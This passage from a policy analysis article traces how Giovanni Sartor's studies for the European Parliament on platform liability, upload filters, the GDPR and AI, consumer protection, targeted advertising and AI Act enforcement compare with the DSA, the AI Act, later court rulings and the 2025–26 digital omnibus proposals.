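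Appeals catch some of the mistakes. In the first three months of 2020 YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos. Users appealed against 165,941 of these removals and won 41,059 of the appeals, almost a quarter. This doesn't give the overall error rate, because nobody appealed against the other 97% of removals.

Sartor and Loreggia concluded that the law should not treat upload filters as a minimum precaution, except against copies or variations of precisely identified items. A platform might have to block one particular video, but not "terrorist propaganda" in general. They would allow a broader duty to monitor only if the law clearly defined the targets, accurate and affordable tools existed, the platform had access to them, and the benefits outweighed the harm to other interests. Their conclusion rests on the technology of 2020. AI has since become much better at interpreting context, so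 the same test might permit more compulsory filtering today.

### What other advisers told the committee

IMCO also heard from people who disagreed with Sartor. Jan Bernd Nordemann wrote two papers for the committee, one on copyright in 2018, with "regulatory action needed" in its title, and one on platforms' duties of care in 2020.

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses the liability exemption for sellers' offers if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of them or control over them, for instance by promoting them or improving their presentation. The judgment gives rightholders a good argument that active hosts should answer for their users' acts. A company that decides which offers millions of people see, and earns money from them, does more than store them. Sartor's own point about fairness supports this view. On his account, though, software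 can promote an offer without anyone at the company learning that a particular perfume is counterfeit. If the company could easily have found out, it should be liable for its carelessness, regardless of how active it was.

Alexandre de Streel and Martin Husovec (2020), in *The e-commerce Directive as the cornerstone of the Internal Market*, were much closer to Sartor. They too wanted to protect search engines and to stop the law from discouraging voluntary precautions, but they would have kept the passivity test and tied it to editorial choices. They also proposed an outside body to settle disputes over removals, with higher fees for platforms that had removed content wrongly. Under their proposal, EU law would allow authorities to impose targeted measures on a host where evidence showed that removal after complaints was failing.

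This has an advantage over Sartor's duty of care, because the platform learns what it has to do before anyone sues it. By his own reasoning, it should then delete lawful speech less often. His approach does more for the victim of a harm that the platform could have prevented cheaply but that no authority had yet considered. It also avoids a dispute over what counts as "editorial". De Streel and Husovec have the better case on certainty, which matters a great deal if the main fear is collateral censorship.

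### What the Digital Services Act accepted and refused

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022. It replaced the directive's rules on liability and added a long list of duties for platforms, including some on advertising. Sartor's main proposals fared as follows:

| Sartor's proposal | The DSA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the hosting exemption | Article 6 keeps it almost unchanged | Accepted |
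| Protect removals in good faith | Article 7 protects diligent efforts in good faith to find and remove illegal content | Accepted for illegal content; Article 7 does not mention content that is merely offensive |
| Cover search engines | Recital 28 says they can benefit if they fit one of the directive's three old categories | Partly accepted |
| Cover active intermediaries | Recital 18 excludes a service whose active role gives it knowledge or control of the content | Refused in principle |
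| Keep the exemption when illegality is unclear | Under Article 16, a complaint proves knowledge only if a diligent host could see the illegality without detailed legal examination | Accepted |
| Withdraw the exemption for a breach of a duty of care | Recital 41 separates the duties from liability for users' content | Refused |
| Define "general" monitoring by the available technology and its effects | Article 8 repeats the old ban without this test | Refused |
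| Give users reasons and a human review | Articles 17 and 20 require reasons and bar fully automated decisions on complaints | Accepted, though software may make the first decision alone |
| Share filtering software and training data | No such duty | Not taken up |

The refusal on active intermediaries matters less than it seems, because Recital 22 covers most of what Sartor wanted to protect. Under the recital, a platform doesn't acquire specific knowledge of illegal content merely because it indexes posts automatically, offers a search function or recommends things to users. But the recital follows a 2021 Court of Justice judgment on YouTube and the file-sharing service Cyando almost word for word. The phrase about detailed legal examination in Article 16 also echoes that judgment.

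The refusal on duties of care was more fundamental. Sartor's central advice was to give platforms wider protection from liability in exchange for a duty of care, but legislators adopted the protection without that condition. Under his scheme, a court could have held a platform liable for a defamatory post that it knew nothing about if its neglect of the duty had helped the post's author. Under the DSA, a platform that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and users can claim compensation for losses that the neglect caused them, but the neglect does not make the platform liable for the post itself.

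The agreement between Sartor's studies and the DSA is weak evidence that he influenced it, because the proposals legislators accepted had many other supporters. De Streel and Husovec also wanted to protect voluntary precautions, as did the Commission, which said in September 2017 that a platform need not lose the liability exemption by looking for illegal content. Sartor's first study came out at about the same time. Its cover is dated October, but CREATe's *Study published investigating proposal changes for internet intermediaries liability* (2017) announced it on 15 September. The Copyright Directive of 2019 already required human review of complaints about removals.

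Platforms still use filters routinely, even though the ban on general monitoring remains. Vargas (2025), in *The digital prior restraints*, cites the view that the EU's position makes filters necessary in practice to avoid liability, especially where platforms have little time to remove content.

### Looking for his name in the official record

The bibliography in Annex 1 of the European Commission's impact assessment for the DSA lists six of the eight studies in IMCO's 2020 series, including those by Nordemann and by de Streel and Husovec, but not Sartor's. It also omits his 2017 analysis and the study on filters. Officials were plainly reading the committee's studies, which makes the omission of his more telling. Still, the Commission calls the list "selective", and an impact assessment can cite other works in its footnotes. The filter study had also come out less than a month before officials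 submitted their draft on 8 October 2020.

Parliament adopted three resolutions on the planned Digital Services Act on 20 October 2020. JURI, which had commissioned the filter study, drafted the one that opposed any new duty to use fully automated checks before publication. Sartor and Loreggia would have allowed compulsory filters for precisely identified items, so Parliament's position was stricter than that of its own experts. Parliament could have reached it without them, because campaigners and academics had argued against upload filters throughout the debate on the Copyright Directive.

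That directive led to the main court case on filters, C-401/19. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the provisions that in practice make large sharing services filter uploads for copyrighted works. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, whose role was to advise the Court on how to rule, recommended that it refuse. In *Republic of Poland v European Parliament, Council of the European Union* (2021), he reasoned that the EU may require some filtering if there are enough safeguards for freedom of expression, and that the directive has them. The Court dismissed Poland's action in April 2022.

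Sartor and Loreggia had also accepted compulsory filtering within limits. But they and the Advocate General relied on the same earlier judgments, including two that rejected blanket copyright filters and one from 2019 that allowed an order to remove posts equivalent to a defamatory one. They could easily have reached similar conclusions without reading each other's work.

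## Advice on data protection, consumers and AI, and what EU law did with it, 2020 to 2026

The GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, doesn't mention AI. In 2020 STOA, the European Parliament's science and technology panel, asked Sartor how far companies and public bodies could use AI without breaking the GDPR. The idea came from the panel's chair, Eva Kaili, according to *GDPR and AI*, a summary Kritikos (2020) wrote for Parliament's research service.

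In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, Sartor (2020) concluded that the GDPR needed no major changes. He found that authorities could apply it without substantially hindering AI or putting European companies at a disadvantage, but that it gave those companies too little guidance. Francesca Lagioia co-wrote the study under his supervision. It overlaps with the consumer study he wrote for IMCO two months earlier and with a 2021 study for JURI on targeted advertising.

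### Where AI strains the GDPR

Three parts of the GDPR cause most of the difficulty. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for a stated purpose and not to reuse them in a way incompatible with it. Data minimisation bars it from using more data than the purpose requires. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. Machine learning is in tension with all three because developers often discover a use for data only after collecting them, want as many examples as possible, and save money when nobody has to review the result.

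Sartor and Lagioia proposed flexible readings of the GDPR. The regulation allows reuse of personal data that is not incompatible with the original purpose, and it generally presumes that statistical reuse is compatible. On their reading, a company could sometimes satisfy data minimisation by making its data harder to connect to people, for instance by replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation), instead of collecting less. Article 22 has wide exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. The statement in the study's summary that "profiling is in principle prohibited" goes too far, because Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions and a lot of profiling doesn't lead to one.

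They also did not want to abolish automated decisions. If a prejudiced manager never hired people from one ethnic group, a program trained on his decisions may learn to reject applicants from the neighbourhoods where that group lives, even without data on their ethnicity. But without the program a person would decide, perhaps the same manager, and even a biased program can be fairer than he is.

### Learning from people and judging them

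Much of the study depends on a distinction between using personal data to learn general patterns and using them for profiling, which means assessing or predicting things about a particular person. For example, a program might learn from thousands of medical records that people with a certain genetic pattern develop cancer more often than others, which is knowledge about a group. If it then finds that pattern in one woman's genetic data and infers that she has a raised risk, it is profiling her. She may not know about the risk herself. Her doctor could use the inference to offer early tests, or her insurer could use it to raise her premium.

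Sartor and Lagioia would treat the inference about the woman as new personal data and protect it as such. They would be more permissive about the learning, as long as the resulting system was socially beneficial and respected people's data protection rights.

The distinction makes sense because the harm usually comes when someone acts on an inference. But the study's account of Cambridge Analytica shows how much can go wrong before then. About 320,000 American voters took a personality test for a few dollars, believing it was for academic research, and gave access to their Facebook pages. The company also collected their friends' pages, from 30 to 50 million people in all. It trained a model on the test-takers, used it to predict the personalities of the others, and sent political advertisements to those it thought it could sway. The profiling was the worst of this, but a regulator who waited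 for it to start would have been too late to prevent the data collection. The requirement of social benefit would rule out this training set, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developer can't know everything that customers will do with it.

### Explanations and late guidance

In 2020, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision about them. Sartor and Lagioia thought the law was uncertain and proposed a duty to explain individual decisions where the technology allowed it and the cost was reasonable. The explanation could be quite general, provided it still let the person contest the result.

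They also wanted anyone who profiles people to have a duty of reasonableness, which would require acceptable criteria and reliable predictions. People should be able to opt out of profiling through a simple interface and enforce their rights collectively, they argued. Above all, they wanted national authorities and the European Data Protection Board, on which those authorities sit, to give companies specific guidance, because vague rules with heavy fines might discourage small companies from starting anything new.

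The EU's Court of Justice has since settled some of this. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of a credit agency's assessment. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data. Giving her only a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. This is close to what Sartor and Lagioia proposed, but the Court was interpreting the GDPR, which already required "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions, and scholars had been arguing over that phrase since 2016.

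The Board issued its guidance on AI models only in December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator. It accepted that developers may be able to rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company use personal data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. It also said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it is insignificant. Language models can sometimes repeat details from their training text, so training on personal data is harder to separate from disclosing them than it seemed in 2020. The Board left most of the assessment to national authorities, case by case, and small companies still have to guess how much of it will apply to them.

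### What Sartor wanted for consumers

In the IMCO study, Sartor worried that traders might now know far more about consumers than consumers knew about traders. To illustrate with invented figures, a shopper who would pay up to €60 for shoes priced at €45 gains €15, but a seller whose software can estimate her limit could charge her €59 and take nearly all of that gain. Sartor wanted the law to specify which grounds for personalising prices were unacceptable, not to ban the practice outright. He also raised the idea of letting people shop anonymously until the terms were fixed.

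Software could also exploit a shopper's anxiety or addiction without anyone designing it to, because it learns what makes people buy. The law on unfair commercial practices already prohibited "undue influence", but traders and judges needed examples of how this applied to algorithms.

His first eight recommendations all had some precedent:

| Recommendation | Already in law or under discussion | Later development |
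|---|---|---|
| (a) Let people easily refuse tracking and targeting | GDPR right to object to direct marketing; Parliament's 2017 vote against denying services to people who refuse tracking | The DSA bans some targeting, but gives adults no general right to untargeted advertising |
| (b) Specify unacceptable grounds for different prices | A 2019 directive makes traders disclose personalised prices | No such list in the DSA or AI Act |
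| (c) Address discrimination in targeting | General anti-discrimination law | The DSA bans targeting by profiles built on sensitive data; the AI Act classes software that targets job advertisements as high-risk |
| (d) Explain when algorithmic advertising is aggressive | The 2005 directive on unfair practices | The Commission issued guidance on data-driven practices in 2021 |
| (e) Clarify when people can contest decisions | GDPR, Article 22 | The SCHUFA ruling |
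| (f) Tell people about tracking and advertising | GDPR information duties; 2019 rules on search rankings | The DSA requires labels and the main reasons why a person sees an advertisement |
| (g) Combine prevention with collective redress | The Commission's 2018 proposal on collective actions | The EU adopted the directive in November 2020 |
| (h) Support AI tools for consumers and stop companies from blocking them | Publicly funded projects such as CLAUDETTE | No general ban on blocking them in the DSA or AI Act |

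Sartor says he based these recommendations on a 2018 paper he co-wrote with Jabłonowska and others. Parliament had also passed a resolution on automated decisions and consumers in February 2020, two months before the study, calling for people to be told how such systems work and how to reach a human who could correct a decision. The committee was therefore already committed to parts of (e) and (f) when it received his advice.

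### Paying with data

The IMCO study left open the large question of whether people may trade their data for services, in which case they should get a fair price, or whether nobody should be able to sell their data at all. EU law had not settled it either.

By September 2021 Sartor favoured restricting the trade. *Regulating targeted and behavioural advertising in digital services* (Sartor, Lagioia and Galli, 2021) starts from the failure of consent. Companies can get most users to agree to almost anything, because nobody has the time or knowledge to assess countless requests. A right to refuse then mostly protects the company, which can cite the user's click as consent.

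Sartor and colleagues proposed making consent more meaningful, through privacy-friendly defaults and standard interfaces, and limiting what people could validly consent to. The possible limits, from least to most strict, were a ban on consent for political targeting, a ban on "take-it-or-leave-it" offers for essential services, and a ban on any exchange of personal data for a service. The strictest option would protect people who can't judge the exchange, but it would also prevent those who understand it from agreeing to it. Websites might earn less and start to charge users. They could still sell contextual advertising, which is based on the page rather than the reader, so free websites would not necessarily disappear.

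This study came nine months after the Commission proposed the DSA, so it could affect only the amendments. In January 2022 Parliament voted that refusing consent to targeted advertising must be no harder than giving it, and that platforms must offer people who refuse other fair ways to use the service. Sartor had recommended almost exactly this in April 2020. Both rules were dropped from the DSA's articles during negotiations with the Council. The articles instead ban advertising based on profiling if it targets children or uses sensitive data such as health or religion. The Digital Markets Act, which applies only to the largest platforms, came closer to his position. It requires them to get consent before combining data from different services and to offer a less personalised alternative to people who refuse.

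The match in January 2022 is good, but Sartor was far from alone in calling for limits on targeted advertising. In 2020, before the DSA proposal, members of Parliament asked the Commission to consider phasing it out, as Pinsent Masons' *The future of targeted advertising in the EU* reported. The Greens presented their own study supporting a ban in October 2021, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, Greens/EFA fuel debate over ban on targeted online advertising*. Sartor and colleagues also noted that Parliament was already discussing less personalised alternatives for the Digital Markets Act.

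### The AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or poverty, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This addresses Sartor's fear of manipulation only in extreme cases. An advertisement that gets an anxious person to overspend a little would probably remain a matter for consumer law. The Act's transparency rules require companies to reveal that a user is talking to a machine or that a picture is artificial, but not that a shop is tracking its customers.

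Article 86 is closer to his proposals. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of the decision. It is narrower than the duty Sartor and Lagioia wanted, since it applies only to certain high-risk uses, but it also covers decisions a person makes with the system's help. The Commission's proposal had no such right, and Parliament added it in 2023.

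The Commission's expert group had warned against manipulation and asked for explicable systems in its ethics guidelines for AI, published in April 2019. Sartor and Lagioia used the same four principles as that group: autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. So the guidelines may well be the common source where their study and the AI Act agree.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied the proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, ten months after the GDPR study. Officials therefore had time to use the study, but the timing does not document that they did. Kritikos's official summary praises the study's proposals as practical, but he had also managed the study as an official. Academics have used the consumer study too. Stefán, in *Challenges of consumer protection regarding artificial intelligence*, calls it one of two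 important studies on the subject, which is evidence that it was read but not that it affected legislation.

### Does the GDPR hold AI back?

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. The Commission now thought the GDPR needed major changes, contrary to what Sartor had said.

Some evidence supports the Commission's view. In a 2024 study of cloud computing records, Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR had made data about 20% more expensive for European companies, which stored 26% less data than comparable American companies. Meta delayed training its models on Europeans' public posts for about a year, from June 2024, after Ireland's regulator intervened. Critics also object to treating coded data as personal when the company holding it can't identify anyone from it. Truth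 on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported a narrower test based on whether the particular holder can identify people.

However, the GDPR was partly meant to reduce data storage, and the cloud study measured data use in general, not AI. Meta did go ahead in 2025 under the existing law. Loosening the rules might not help European companies either. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in its statement *AI* that these companies have neither the data nor the capital of their American rivals, who would gain most. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in *The Digital Omnibus* that the package reduces companies' obligations without making them more accountable.

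Sartor's finding that authorities could apply the GDPR without substantially hindering AI holds up fairly well as a statement of what the regulation permits, and eventually they mostly did apply it that way. But he also warned that uncertainty would do harm, and the delays suggest that it did. Quoting the finding without the warning makes him sound more satisfied with the GDPR than he was.

The omnibus includes some of his ideas without the conditions he attached. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wanted coded data to stop counting as personal for a company without the means to re-identify people. Sartor and Lagioia had argued that not all data should count as personal merely because someone could re-identify the people concerned, but they wanted a strict ban on unlawful re-identification. The idea predates 2020, since the Court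 of Justice had considered in its 2016 *Breyer* judgment what the holder of data could reasonably find out.

The Commission also wanted to let companies rely on legitimate interest both to train AI systems and to operate them. Sartor and Lagioia were lenient only about training. They wanted stricter duties once a company uses a system to assess people, because it is then profiling them.

The member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition of personal data but agreed to make it easier to use data for AI, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. noyb says that this would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful. The Council's text refers to people's right to object, but noyb points out that they already have that right. Negotiations can't begin until Parliament adopts its own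 position, which it had not done by late October. Almost all of Parliament's political groups criticised the Commission's plans, Ermert reports in *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI*, so it may resist.

The AI Act amendments moved much faster. Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. They postpone the obligations for high-risk systems and ban "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of people without their consent. An article on Verfassungsblog, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), complains that postponing the obligations did not remove the excessive burden on high-risk systems.

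### Using AI to enforce the AI Act

Sartor also finds the AI Act too complicated, but he has proposed a different remedy. In *Compliance and enforcement in the AIA through AI*, Micklitz and Sartor (2024) call the Act a "hypertrophic document of 144 pages". They describe a complicated system of national and European authorities, many short of staff and expertise, that must share information about risks and often disagree about when a risk justifies action. They propose giving these authorities their own AI tools.

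Such tools could test whether a system is equally accurate for different groups of people or search a company's technical documents for missing information. They could help authorities communicate, produce explanations under Article 86, and check whether a model has copied protected works. In the most ambitious proposal, which combines the two halves of Sartor's career, a language model would extract the facts from a company's documents, and a program containing the legal rules in symbolic form would work out whether the company had broken them.

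Micklitz and Sartor offer CLAUDETTE as a promising example but acknowledge its limits. It analyses public contracts and assesses only their wording. An AI company's technical documents are confidential and may leave out whatever is legally doubtful, so an authority also has to check whether they are true. Another risk is that companies will use language models to write these documents and authorities will use language models to read them, which would produce a lot of paperwork but little knowledge of the system itself. Micklitz and Sartor do insist on human control, and that authorities should not depend on the companies they supervise for their tools.

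The Commission has tried to simplify enforcement by centralising it. Its AI Office already has sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the omnibus proposal would have extended this power to AI systems built into very large platforms, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). This would involve fewer authorities, though the AI Office would still need ways to inspect so many systems.

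Sartor has kept writing about these laws for academic readers. The University of Bologna lists a commentary on Article 86 with Lagioia, a chapter on personalised prices with Jabłonowska and Lagioia, and a chapter on language models and the AI Act with Giovanni De Gregorio and Giuseppe Muto. It lists no new study for Parliament in 2024 or 2025. Sartor doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the omnibus, but De Gregorio has. In *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness*, he and Hannah Ruschemeier consider it legitimate to fear that the omnibus will dilute the EU's protection of rights.
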